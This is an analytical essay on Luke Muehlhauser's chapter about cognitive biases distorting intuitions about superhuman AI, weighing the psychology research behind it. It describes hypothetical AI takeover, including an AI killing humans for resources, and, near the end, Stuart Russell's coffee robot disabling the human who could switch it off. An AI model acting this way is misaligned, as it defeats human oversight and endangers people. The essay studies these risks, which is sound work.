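# "Not Built to Think About AI": Luke Muehlhauser's argument that evolved intuitions mislead people about machine intelligence

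## What the chapter says and where it came from

*Not Built to Think About AI* is the sixth of fifteen chapters in *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, Luke Muehlhauser's book for general readers about superhuman AI, meaning a machine that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. In this short chapter, Muehlhauser argues that people's intuitions about such a machine come from films they remember and from mental shortcuts that served our ancestors well enough, and that these intuitions usually leave people too calm. Most of the chapter's ideas come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute Muehlhauser ran, who had developed them at greater length some years earlier.

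Muehlhauser came to AI through a blog about atheism. In *My Own Story*, the book's first chapter, he describes losing his Christian faith, wondering how he could have been so confident of things without evidence, and finding Less Wrong, a website about rationality, around 2010. There he read a paragraph by the mathematician I. J. Good about machines that design better machines. He writes that it "ran me over like a train". He spent a week looking for counterarguments, then quit his job in Los Angeles and moved to Berkeley to work for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He soon became its executive director, the post he held when he wrote the chapter. He was therefore not a neutral party, and he asks readers to take him "with a solid serving of salt". The institute later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2015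 Muehlhauser joined the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, where he leads grantmaking on AI governance and international policy.

The book began as a series of web posts called *Facing the Singularity*, the title used in the Computer History Museum's biography of Muehlhauser. According to date stamps on the book's website, chapter 5 was posted on 7 December 2011, chapter 6 on 15 December and chapter 14 the following March. MIRI announced the ebook on 13 April 2013 and let buyers choose the price.

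The argument draws on the heuristics and biases programme, the experimental study of systematic errors in judgement that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began. A heuristic is a mental shortcut for judging something, often right but sometimes wrong in a predictable way. A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgement, often produced by a heuristic. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, gives the example that most people wrongly guess that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter, because words beginning with R are easier to recall. They are using ease of recall as a heuristic, and the bias is the error that results.

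Muehlhauser uses a stricter definition in the second chapter, *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality*. He counts something as a cognitive bias only if it breaks a rule of logic, probability theory or decision theory in a characteristic way. On that definition, nobody can call an estimate biased without saying which rule it breaks.

### The chapter's place in the book

Four chapters on rationality come before this one. Muehlhauser divides what he calls technical rationality into a normative part, about how people should reason, and a descriptive part, about how they do. He calls the normative part *The Laws of Thought*, which is also the title of chapter 4. It consists of logic for working out what follows from what, probability theory for reasoning under uncertainty, and decision theory for choosing actions. From decision theory he takes the rule that people should maximise expected utility.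 An action's expected utility is calculated by giving each possible outcome a number for how much the person wants it, multiplying that number by the outcome's probability, and adding up the results. His example is a parent with an injured leg who thinks of sending a young daughter across a freeway for ice cream. A 60% chance of ice cream worth 40 units adds 24. A 5% chance of the child's death, at minus 274,000 units, subtracts 13,700. The total is minus 13,676, so the parent should choose a different action.

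The descriptive part is chapter 5, *The Crazy Robot's Rebellion*, which catalogues biases and ends with a call for debiasing, meaning training or procedures to reduce them. Chapter 6 applies this catalogue to AI. Muehlhauser argues mostly in chapters 12 to 14 that superhuman AI is coming and would be dangerous by default. He therefore explains why readers will be inclined to disbelieve his conclusion before he has given them the full argument for it.

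That later case depends on the intelligence explosion of the book's title, which Good described in 1965. If someone built a machine that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity, it would also surpass humans at designing machines. It could then design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. In Muehlhauser's own chapter on the idea, the process starts slowly, with human programmers improving the system until it can make improvements large enough to lead to further improvements. After that, he writes, people would be in the position of chimpanzees watching humans take over the world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the term to AI that speeds up research enough to fit a century of technological progress into a few years. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*,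 objects that the idea rests on growth assumptions its defenders have not supported. Chapter 6's argument requires only that a machine far more capable than people arrives, whether quickly or slowly.

### From *The Terminator* to the laws of thought

Muehlhauser opens with the *Terminator* films, in which an AI called Skynet becomes self-aware, kills billions of people and sends robots after the survivors. He then turns to an interview that the American broadcaster NPR aired in January 2011. Keefe Roedersheimer, a programmer at eBay, said that a real machine superintelligence would be much worse than the films. When the reporter, Martin Kaste, asked what could be worse than people hiding in ruins while lasers shoot at them, Roedersheimer replied that all the people would be dead.

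Muehlhauser's explanation has two steps. First, an AI with almost any goal could use more matter and energy, and human bodies contain some. He quotes Yudkowsky's line that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Second, a superhuman AI would foresee that people would resist, which would make them a threat to its goal, so removing them quickly would maximise its expected utility. The AI would not need to hate people. His sample goals are maximising oil production and proving the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem in mathematics. The argument relies heavily on the claim that this is true of "most goals", and Muehlhauser leaves that claim to be defended in other chapters.

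Next he makes fun of Skynet's methods. He argues that a competent attacker would strike everywhere at once, without warning and in a way that nobody could counter, rather than build human-shaped robots that throw people into walls. He suggests nuclear weapons or an engineered virus. He mentions that the 1918 influenza, which nobody designed, killed 3% of the world's population, and cites a news story claiming that a Dutch team's variant of bird flu could kill half of humanity. He does not call either scenario likely, and his argument depends on neither. He uses them to show how a real attack would differ from a good story. Screenwriters write fights that either side could win because audiences like them, and he borrows from the philosopher Nick Bostrom the observation that films about humanity suddenly dying out are hard to think of.

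Muehlhauser then turns to the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. He grants that it is quick, takes little effort and is often right, and that it was reasonable for it to evolve in an environment where nobody could look up the real frequencies. It misleads people when vivid events are rare, which is how he explains why people fear flying more than driving. He supposes that when people are asked about superhuman AI, their brains search for examples in the same way, find only fictional ones, and judge each scenario by how well it matches them. Yudkowsky calls this generalization from fictional evidence, which means treating events in stories as if they were observed cases. Muehlhauser infers that people do this from how they judge other risks, and qualifies the claim with "most likely". He offers no experiment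 on beliefs about AI.

He lists five more errors, though the first is availability again, this time making an event seem less likely. Nobody has seen an AI wipe out humanity, so this seems extremely unlikely, and in the closest fictional equivalents, such as alien invasion films, the heroes win at the last minute.

The second error concerns conjunctive events, which need several things all to happen, and disjunctive events, which need only one of several. People overestimate the probability of the first kind and underestimate that of the second. Muehlhauser gives no numbers, but Yudkowsky has an example. If seven independent events are each 90% likely, the chance that all seven happen is about 48% (0.9^7). If seven independent mishaps are each 10% likely, the chance of at least one is about 52%. Muehlhauser applies this to AI by arguing that a good outcome needs X, Y and Z all to happen,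 while a bad outcome can come about in many separate ways. If he is right about AI, people will be too hopeful, but no experiment on human judgement can establish that he is.

Anchoring is the pull of a starting number or image on a later estimate, even when people know it to be irrelevant. Muehlhauser misdescribes an experiment on this, saying that a number from a wheel of fortune affects people's guesses at how many countries there are in Africa. Participants actually estimated the percentage of African countries that belong to the United Nations, as he had reported correctly one chapter earlier. The mistake doesn't affect his argument. He says that readers will start from *The Terminator* and adjust away from it too little, even after he has told them that it is irrelevant. The film is an odd anchor for complacency, since billions die in it. The false comfort has to come from the survivors,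 who can fight back and might win.

The last two items are the affect heuristic and scope insensitivity. The affect heuristic is judging risks and benefits by whether a thing feels good or bad. People admire intelligence, so they may expect an intelligent machine to be kind. Scope insensitivity is caring only a little more about a harm when it has many times more victims. Muehlhauser puts it more strongly, saying that a hundred thousand deaths motivate us no more than a hundred. Unlike the other items, scope insensitivity affects only how much people would do about a disaster, not how probable one seems.

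His remedy is to watch for these errors, resist them, and reason by the laws of thought. The chapter gives no worked method for doing so, but in chapter 5 Muehlhauser offers practical advice: ask why your first judgement might be wrong, and notice an intuitive answer in time to override it. He illustrates the second with a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people say that the ball costs ten cents, but algebra shows that it costs five. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for superhuman AI, so people can use the laws of thought to check an estimate about it, but not to derive one.

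### The argument in steps

Muehlhauser writes conversationally and never numbers his premises. Put in order, they run like this:

1. People judge how probable an event is largely by how easily examples of it come to mind.
2. This shortcut fails when the examples that come to mind are a poor sample of what happens.
3. Nobody has met a superhuman AI, so the examples that come to mind are all fictional.
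4. Storytellers choose events that make good stories, and the sudden, total defeat of humanity makes a bad one.
5. So people's intuitions about superhuman AI are unreliable.
6. A superhuman AI with almost any goal would do best by removing humans, and could do it quickly.
7. Fiction, the lack of any precedent, errors about conjunctive and disjunctive events, and warm feelings about intelligence all lower people's estimate of that outcome, while scope insensitivity weakens their response to whatever risk they do see.
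8. So people's intuitions about superhuman AI err towards complacency.
9. People should therefore set those intuitions aside and reason by logic, probability theory and decision theory.

Muehlhauser does not distinguish between step 5, that intuitions about AI are unreliable, and step 8, that they are wrong in a particular direction. Step 5 needs only the four premises above it, which concern human memory and the habits of storytellers. Step 8 also needs step 6, because nobody can tell which way a guess is wrong without an independent idea of the right answer. Someone could accept everything up to step 5, reject step 6, and conclude that Hollywood has made people far too frightened of a harmless technology. Step 8 also requires the biases to skew judgment mostly in one direction, which critics dispute.

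Step 5 also limits how anyone can defend step 6. Many readers find it absurd that a machine built to do mathematics would kill everyone, and others find it chillingly plausible. By Muehlhauser's reasoning, neither reaction is strong evidence, including his own, so only argument can support step 6. The remedy in step 9 is better supported because it follows from step 5 regardless of the direction in which intuitions err.

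### What Muehlhauser took from Yudkowsky

The central idea comes from Yudkowsky's essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, published on 16 October 2007. He had coined the phrase in a 2003 talk. Like the chapter, the essay begins with people bringing up *The Terminator* when AI is mentioned, and it contains the same quotation from Bostrom. Muehlhauser also took the line "Remembered fictions rush in and do your thinking for you" from the essay's closing sentence. He puts it in quotation marks and links to the essay, but doesn't name Yudkowsky there.

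The list of five errors follows Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on cognitive biases, which he had circulated as a draft in 2006. Muehlhauser lists availability, conjunctions, anchoring, affect and scope in the same order as Yudkowsky, who discusses other biases in between. On the website, the word "others" that introduces the list links to Yudkowsky's text. Yudkowsky was writing about every kind of global catastrophe. When he called human extinction a disjunctive event, he meant extinction from any cause, whereas Muehlhauser narrowed the point to AI.

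He also left Yudkowsky's closing warning out of chapter 6. Yudkowsky cautions against enjoying the diagnosis of other people's biases too much, and says that anyone who thinks an opponent has made a psychological error should first show where the opponent has the facts wrong. Chapter 5 does mention that knowing about biases can make people better at defending whatever they already believe.

The chapter never uses the word "anthropomorphism" (expecting humanlike properties in something that is not human), though readers may expect it to. Muehlhauser comes close to the idea when he mocks Skynet's human-shaped robots and when he doubts that an intelligent machine would be benevolent, but he attributes the robots' shape to storytelling and the belief in benevolence to the affect heuristic. The argument that people go wrong by picturing an AI as a kind of person is Yudkowsky's, from other writings.

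Most of these debts don't appear in the book's footnotes or bibliography. The bibliography lists only one work by Yudkowsky, his 2008 chapter on AI risk, and omits both the essay on fiction and the chapter on biases. The footnotes to chapter 6 cite only two works of psychology, a 1978 study of how people judge causes of death and Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 survey of heuristics. For affect and scope insensitivity, Muehlhauser links only to Less Wrong posts.

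## The case that mental shortcuts mislead people about AI

Muehlhauser relies on experiments about causes of death, drowning birds and African countries. None of them involved machines. Each finding supports his argument only if it holds up in later research and also applies to superhuman AI.

### Causes of death

The experiment he describes most fully is about causes of death. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, showed 106 pairs of causes to 111 students in Oregon and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation. For each pair, they asked which cause killed more Americans and how many times more. Disease killed 15.4 times as many as accidents. The students' average answer was 1.62, and Muehlhauser bases his statement that people thought accidents about as deadly as disease on this figure. However, 57% of the students knew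 that disease killed more, and the rest chose accidents. Muehlhauser omits the League members' average, which was 11.6 and fairly close to the correct ratio.

Other answers were worse. Stroke killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet the students estimated on average that accidents killed 25 times as many people as stroke. Only about a third of each group knew that suicide was more common than homicide. Muehlhauser writes that it was twice as common, but the actual difference was about 30%. Lichtenstein and colleagues attributed many of these errors to the availability heuristic, noting that a local newspaper had reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides. In a follow-up that Yudkowsky cites, people's errors correlated at 0.85 and 0.89 with selective reporting in two newspapers. If news coverage influences estimates of familiar risks that much, films could plausibly determine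 estimates of a risk nobody has experienced.

Later research has cast doubt on this explanation. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, pointed out that researchers had used availability to explain such results after the fact, without testing its predictions. They compared four ways people might judge which causes of death are more common. People might count the deaths they remember among family, friends and acquaintances. They might go by how familiar the name of a cause feels. They might roughly know the true frequencies but give answers that are too close to the average. Or they might know only the typical death toll for a category, such as natural hazards, and apply it to everything in it. Counting remembered deaths and roughly knowing the frequencies predicted people's choices about equally well, and both did clearly better than familiarity or categories.

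Hertwig and colleagues also showed that random error can look like bias. People seem to overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones, but the pattern reversed when the researchers predicted the true figures from people's guesses. Random error in the guesses produces this reversal even when people have no bias.

In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) then reanalysed the 1978 data together with later data from Germany and Switzerland. The media overreported dramatic deaths in all three datasets, but people overestimated them only in the original one. Across all three, the evidence favoured no difference between dramatic and undramatic causes by about seven to one. Deaths in people's own circles predicted their estimates, but media coverage did not. The two later samples were small, at 45 and 85 people, and Pachur had worked on both studies. However, he also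 checked eight other datasets that had recorded only people's estimates, and most showed no such bias either.

This weakens Muehlhauser's example more than his conclusion. He assumes that people use whatever comes to mind, whereas Pachur suggests that they discount sources they consider uninformative and rely on cases among people they know. Nobody knows anyone who was killed by a superhuman AI, and Hertwig and colleagues suggest that people who can't recall a case from their own circle may fall back on a sense of familiarity. For superhuman AI, much of that familiarity would come from fiction. So the availability heuristic may still mislead people about AI, though neither study tested this.

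Muehlhauser also uses availability to explain why people dismiss things that have never happened. He could have supported this with better evidence, such as the research Yudkowsky cites on people who live on flood plains. They turn down flood insurance even when the government subsidises it heavily, and they seem to treat the worst recent flood as the worst possible. Dams prevent small floods, so people take fewer precautions, and the rare large flood then does so much damage that the yearly average rises. Human extinction is an extreme case of an event that nobody remembers. However, the same habit should make people underrate the chance of an unprecedented success, so it can encourage gloom about AI as well as calm.

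### Films as evidence

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky argues that people treat the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films as a historical case, as if it had happened on another planet, and ask whether history will repeat itself. He does not claim that they believe the films, and notes that nobody who had seen them hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the war.

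He has another objection, unrelated to memory. A forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes, but a novelist has to choose one and fill in the details, and every detail makes that exact future less probable. He measures this in bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of possibilities. He treats the plot of *The Matrix* as a 100-bit proposition, or one possibility among roughly 10^30. Someone who starts by asking whether it will come true has skipped the 98 bits of evidence needed to make it worth considering. The numbers are only illustrative, but the point is sound. Most of the work in forecasting is deciding which possibilities deserve attention, and people who start from a film let its writers decide for them. Writers are a poor guide because they need a plot that entertains. Bostrom wrote of extinction films that sudden extinction may be much more probable than a heroic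 victory over robots, but it "wouldn't be much fun to watch".

One objection is that fiction can contain its writer's serious thinking. A novelist who knows a subject well may give a character better analysis than a neighbour would offer in conversation, and nobody proposes ignoring the neighbour. According to *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), some science fiction has contributed greatly to the understanding of AI and its risks. Yudkowsky can accept this, since he allows that a writer's choices deserve some weight if they reflect the writer's own best forecast. He rules out citing the events of the plot as evidence, because they didn't happen.

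Fiction does change what people believe about small facts. In *Learning errors from fiction* (Marsh and Fazio, 2006), students read stories containing false statements and then took a general knowledge test. They repeated errors from the stories even after being warned that the stories contained some. But picking up a wrong fact from a story is very different from picking up a belief about how likely something is.

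The experiment closest to Muehlhauser's subject concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, who describe their study on the website Good Authority, surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They asked half the sample about the science fiction they had seen before asking about the weapons, and the other half afterwards. They also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers. Neither the order of the questions nor the name had a significant effect across the sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if the questions about films came first. Since people choose which films they watch, these viewers may already have differed from the rest.

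Both results fit poorly with Muehlhauser's idea that films make people complacent. Most people's attitudes did not change, and where fiction did seem to matter, it was associated with more alarm. The experiment doesn't refute him, because opposing a weapon is different from estimating the odds of extinction. Other research on fiction is just as mixed. In three experiments in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics.

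*Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) offers better support. It reports interviews with 60 students in Budapest who were not studying science or technology, half conducted before ChatGPT appeared and half after. Fifty students brought up science fiction without prompting. Eight said it had not influenced them, though seven of those eight had brought it up themselves. Most thought the films exaggerated a real problem. They expected something milder and put the dramatic scenarios 100 to 200 years away. This looks much like the process Muehlhauser describes, in which people start from the film and adjust. The interviews cannot show that the students adjusted too little, since nobody knows the right answer.

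Two other findings from these interviews complicate his case. The students described disasters more easily than good futures, which, according to the availability heuristic, should make disasters seem more likely to them. Students interviewed after ChatGPT's release also relied less on films, because they had used AI themselves. Muehlhauser's premise that people know only fictional examples was easier to defend in 2011. Chatbots are not superhuman AIs, but they are real examples from which people can extrapolate.

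Films may also encourage complacency by making a serious argument sound silly, though Muehlhauser doesn't discuss this effect. According to *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, critics often attack the plots of films instead of the scientific hypotheses. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because they resemble science fiction.

### Adding up the ways to fail

Yudkowsky's two calculations about seven events are equivalent. A 10% chance of a mishap is a 90% chance of avoiding it, so avoiding seven independent mishaps has the same probability as seven independent 90% events all happening, which is 48%. The remaining 52% is the chance of at least one mishap. People tend to start from the 90% or the 10% and adjust too little, so they overestimate the chance that everything will go right and underestimate the chance that something will go wrong. With twenty events,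 the chance that all go right drops to 12%.

The calculation is correct only if the seven events are independent. If one cause determined all of them, the chance that all went right would stay at 90%. Muehlhauser's argument therefore works only if a good outcome from AI has many requirements that can fail separately, which critics dispute.

People do seem to have difficulty reasoning about risks that build up over repeated exposures, such as eating several portions of tainted food. In a paper on these problems, the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird describes them as extraordinarily hard for people without training. In two experiments, people did better when the wording directed them to the relevant cases.

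Yudkowsky also discusses the conjunction fallacy, a related error in which people judge two things together more probable than one of them alone. In the standard experiment, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Of 88 students, 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Professional forecasters made a similar mistake in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen and Russia would also invade Poland, and gave a higher figure.

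When Yudkowsky posted a draft of this material to the SL4 mailing list, Loosemore (2006), in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, replied that the students had understood the question. In ordinary conversation, a person who offers "bank teller and feminist" and "bank teller" as alternatives usually means the second as "bank teller and not a feminist", which makes the students' answer sensible. In another experiment, one group judged how likely a deadly flood was, and another judged how likely a deadly flood caused by an earthquake was. Loosemore suggested that the first group may never have thought of earthquakes, in which case the two groups were imagining different events. He admitted that he had not tested this.

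His explanation of the Linda result is plausible, but conventions of polite conversation can't explain every case. For example, they don't explain how students chose in a bet Yudkowsky describes, which used a die with four green faces and two red ones. Students picked a sequence of colours and won $25 if it appeared somewhere in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, so it could never appear without the shorter one. Of 125 students playing for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence.

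Gigerenzer raises a more basic objection in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*. He argues that most of these so-called errors do not violate probability theory, because judging a single case differs from judging how often something happens in a group. He writes that researchers who respect that distinction can make the conjunction fallacy and overconfidence disappear or even reverse. Superhuman AI is a single case. If Gigerenzer is right, someone who misjudges its probability may be unwise or ill-informed, but it is hard to say which rule they have broken, and Muehlhauser's definition of a bias requires a broken rule.

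Loosemore's other point matters more for arguments about AI. People who predict the future often list several factors that might contribute, without meaning that all of them must happen. Multiplying the factors' probabilities then misrepresents the prediction. Many optimists therefore haven't made the calculation error they are accused of, but the 48% still applies to any optimist whose prediction requires everything to go right.

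### Anchors, feelings and large numbers

Anchoring is the best established of these effects. In the wheel of fortune experiment, people who saw the wheel stop at 15 gave a median estimate that African countries made up 25% of the United Nations' members, while those who saw it stop at 65 said 45%. Paying participants for accuracy did not change the effect. Yudkowsky adds an experiment on when Einstein first visited the United States, in which the absurd anchors 1215 and 1992 influenced answers as much as the reasonable anchors 1905 and 1939. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues repeated four anchoring questions with 36 groups of participants and found large effects. Their anchors were true statements, such as that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York, so relying on them was more reasonable than relying on a random number.

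The argument is weakest where it moves from numbers to films. All these experiments gave people a number and asked for a number, but *The Terminator* doesn't supply one. Yudkowsky reasons that if a brief glimpse of a number can shift an estimate, a whole film should shift it more. This is a guess, because a film is longer and more vivid than a number but also easier to recognise as irrelevant.

For the affect heuristic, he cites an experiment that Melissa Finucane and colleagues published in 2000. They gave people information that changed how risky or how beneficial a technology such as nuclear power seemed. People who read that the benefits were high judged the risks to be lower, although they had learned nothing about the risks. Information about risks likewise changed their judgments of the benefits, and time pressure made the link much stronger. Yudkowsky admits that he once showed the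 same pattern, expecting more benefit from AI than from any other technology while feeling "not the least anxiety" about it.

This finding carries over to AI more easily than most of the others, because the original subject was technology that people knew little about. But someone who hopes AI will cure cancer will tend to underrate its dangers, while someone who thinks it will take their job will tend to overrate them. Finucane's experiment didn't test Muehlhauser's own claim, that people admire intelligence and so expect an intelligent machine to be kind.

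Scope insensitivity is real, but Muehlhauser exaggerates it when he says that a hundred thousand deaths motivate people no more than a hundred. In the standard experiment, three groups were asked how much extra tax they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. They offered an average of $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If people responded to human deaths in the same way, Muehlhauser would be right. One study of human lives that Yudkowsky cites did find no effect when the number of lives saved rose tenfold. But in another, about chlorinated drinking water, researchers raised the yearly risk from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths per thousand people, roughly 600 times, and the amount people would pay to remove it rose about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. On that curve, going from a hundred deaths to a hundred thousand would also raise concern about fourfold, which is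 far less than a thousandfold but still an increase. Payments are also an imperfect measure of concern, because people's incomes limit how much they can pay.

### Does debiasing work?

Muehlhauser tells readers to watch for these errors and resist them. In the study of causes of death that he cites, Lichtenstein and colleagues tested nearly the same advice, and it failed. They told 30 students that vivid memories and media publicity distort such estimates, and asked them not to let this happen. They then compared the students' judgments of 31 pairs of causes with those of 22 unwarned students and of the students in the original experiment. The warned group did best on 10 pairs, the unwarned group on 12 and the original group on 9. In a second attempt, the researchers showed people earlier wrong answers and asked for better ones. People who also received an explanation of the errors improved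 53.8% of the answers on average, compared with 52.4% for those who received no explanation.

Warnings also do little against other biases. Telling people to avoid anchoring barely reduces it. In a mock negligence case that Yudkowsky describes, 57% of people who knew that a flood had happened found a city negligent for not preventing it, compared with 24% of those who didn't know. Telling people to ignore hindsight lowered the 57% only to 56%.

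More demanding methods do better. Readers absorbed fewer errors when Marsh and Fazio made them check for mistakes after every sentence, although Dreyer (2013) notes that they still repeated about 5% of the errors they had spotted. Training with feedback also helps. In one experiment, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer to a factual question, so only 2% of the answers should have fallen outside. At first 34% did, and after the researchers scored the answers and explained the problem at length, 19% did. The training removed nearly half of the error, but people were still far too confident.

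The most relevant later trials come from forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored in the 2010s. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues gave some participants less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning. Over four years, the training made their forecasts of world events 6 to 11% more accurate than those of an untrained group. This is good evidence that a short course can improve people's judgment of real, uncertain events, but only modestly.

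Those forecasters could find out fairly soon whether they were right. Nobody can score a forecast about superhuman AI until such a machine exists, so people who follow Muehlhauser's advice lack the feedback that made the calibration training work. They can practise on nearer questions, such as how well next year's models will perform on a given test, but it is unknown whether that skill would carry over to forecasts about superhuman AI.

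## Whether thinking of AI in human terms misleads

People can also predict what a machine will do by asking what they would do in its place. Muehlhauser doesn't discuss this habit, but Yudkowsky treats it as a main source of error about AI. Two prominent scientists accuse people who fear AI of the same mistake. Some researchers who build language models now recommend the habit, within limits, because the models learned from human writing. The three camps disagree mainly about where an AI's motives would come from.

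### Imagining being the machine

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) considers an adaptation that needs ten genes, each carried by half the population. If the genes are independent, only one organism in 1,024 (2^10) has all ten. Complicated machinery can therefore evolve only if nearly every member of the species has the parts. Human brains are complicated, so people share a basic design and differ in the details. This lets them predict one another easily by imagining being the other person. The method worked for our ancestors because every powerful intelligence they met was human.

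The trouble with this method is that it produces an answer for any mind. Covers of old pulp magazines showed giant insects carrying off women in torn dresses. Yudkowsky suspects that the artists never asked whether an insect would want a woman. They found the women attractive and treated attractiveness as a property of the women themselves. An artist who sees the problem might still defend the picture by saying that advanced insects could re-engineer themselves to like soft skin, but an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to make that change.

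Yudkowsky pictures a map of all possible minds, which he calls mind design space. Humans occupy a tiny dot, all life on Earth fills a slightly larger one, and the rest is open to AI. In his essay *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, he compares having a word for AI to having a word for everything that isn't a duck. Two AIs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia, so he says that asking what "AIs" will do is a trick question.

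The map shows that an AI need not be humanlike, but not how likely engineers are to build a humanlike one, because they don't pick minds from the map at random. It also makes Muehlhauser's claim about what an AI with "most goals" would do harder to justify. If AIs have so little in common, he needs a reason that holds whatever their design. His reason is that more matter and energy would help with almost any goal.

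Yudkowsky thinks anthropomorphism mostly makes people too calm. AI researchers may expect a friendly machine without knowing what would make it friendly. People also hear "intelligence" and think of the gap between Einstein and an ordinary person, when the gap between humans and mice is more relevant. They then imagine a machine that is good at chess and conclude that it would be no match for guns or money, though human intelligence produced both. But anthropomorphism can also frighten people, for example if they picture AI as a resentful slave.

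### The computer called Uncomp

Yudkowsky's experimental evidence comes from *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity* (Barrett and Keil, 1996), which describes research on how students think about God. Students listened to short stories and then judged whether statements had been in them. In one story, a boy caught between rocks in a river prays while God is answering another prayer elsewhere, and God soon pushes a rock aside. One false statement was that God had just finished answering the other prayer. On a questionnaire, 94% of students said that God can do several mental activities at once. Yet they accepted false statements of this kind 61% of the time, while answering 86% of the ordinary questions about the stories correctly.

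Another 15 students heard nearly the same stories about Uncomp, a supercomputer in the year 4093. Uncomp consists of tiny sensors and effectors on every square centimetre of the Earth. It has no central processor, never moves and does many things at once. The students heard this description twice, and only one made a mistake in a quiz on it. They then got 49.1% of the questions about Uncomp's nature and 81.5% of the ordinary questions right, and some remembered Uncomp moving.

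Yudkowsky goes too far in concluding from the Uncomp experiment that people who consciously believe an AI is unlike a human still imagine it as one. The students had learned about Uncomp minutes earlier and had no settled beliefs about it to contradict. Barrett and Keil think the description was most likely too new and complicated to apply while following a story, so students may have fallen back on a human model because it was easier. Guessing would also have produced a score of about 50%. Most importantly, the questions were about location, attention and the senses, not what Uncomp wanted, so the experiment can't show that people expect an AI to share human kindness or ambition.

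In a later experiment, students could read the stories at their own pace. Some read about three invented beings, Mog, Beebo and Swek, and could look back at descriptions of the beings' powers. These students scored 92.5% after an adjustment for mistakes on ordinary questions. Others read about God after being told to think of God as "radically different from a human". They scored 55.9%, no better than students who weren't told this, who scored 62.2%. General advice failed, as it did with the warnings about vivid causes of death, but a specific description that students could consult worked. People may therefore reason fairly well about a particular AI if they have its documentation in front of them, but nobody can give them an equivalent description of superhuman AI.

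Heiphetz and colleagues (2015), reviewing later research, also find that adults distinguish God's mind from human minds much more clearly in what they say than in their implicit responses. One explanation they propose is anchoring, in which people use the human mind as a starting point for thinking about God's.

### Expecting a machine to act mechanically

MIRI restated Yudkowsky's argument in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares. The supplement also describes the opposite error, mechanomorphism, which is expecting an AI to behave like a simple machine.

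MIRI's example is Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, who assumed that a machine without the human way of playing would play worse. He associated intelligence with intuition and imagination, and said in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him. In 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue stunned him by giving up a pawn for a long-term advantage, a move he called "wonderful and extremely human". He won that match, decided that the machine's intelligence was inflexible, and lost to it the following year. Deep Blue had no intuition about pawns and no passion for chess, but it searched so many possible continuations that long-term consequences affected its choice of moves.

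MIRI also criticises bad arguments for its own conclusion. It rejects the idea that AIs will take revenge for unpaid work, because that assumes they have human feelings. It also rejects the story in which an AI wipes out humanity by blindly following an order, because a machine that predicted the world well enough would know what people had meant. MIRI worries that such a machine would know and not care. Muehlhauser's scenario avoids both errors, because his imagined AI neither hates people nor misunderstands them, but avoiding them doesn't establish what an AI would want.

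### Does fear of AI project a human drive?

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, think an AI would have whatever goals people built into it. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), they argue that fear of a takeover confuses intelligence with the drive to dominate. Intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank and offspring, so people expect it to come with a drive to dominate. But intelligence only supplies the means to a goal, and no more creates that drive than horns do. Orangutans are intelligent, yet they live mostly alone and the females don't seek dominance. Animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI never went through.

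This is close to Muehlhauser's argument in reverse, since Zador and LeCun think that evolved intuitions leave people too frightened of AI.

However, Muehlhauser's argument doesn't require AI to have a drive to dominate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made this point to LeCun in a public exchange on Facebook after the essay appeared. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch it off first, and the robot has a button that disables the human. If the chance of being switched off is 1%, pressing the button raises the robot's chance of delivering the coffee from 99% to 100%. The robot therefore does best by pressing it, even without hatred or a survival instinct. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, are useful for very different goals.

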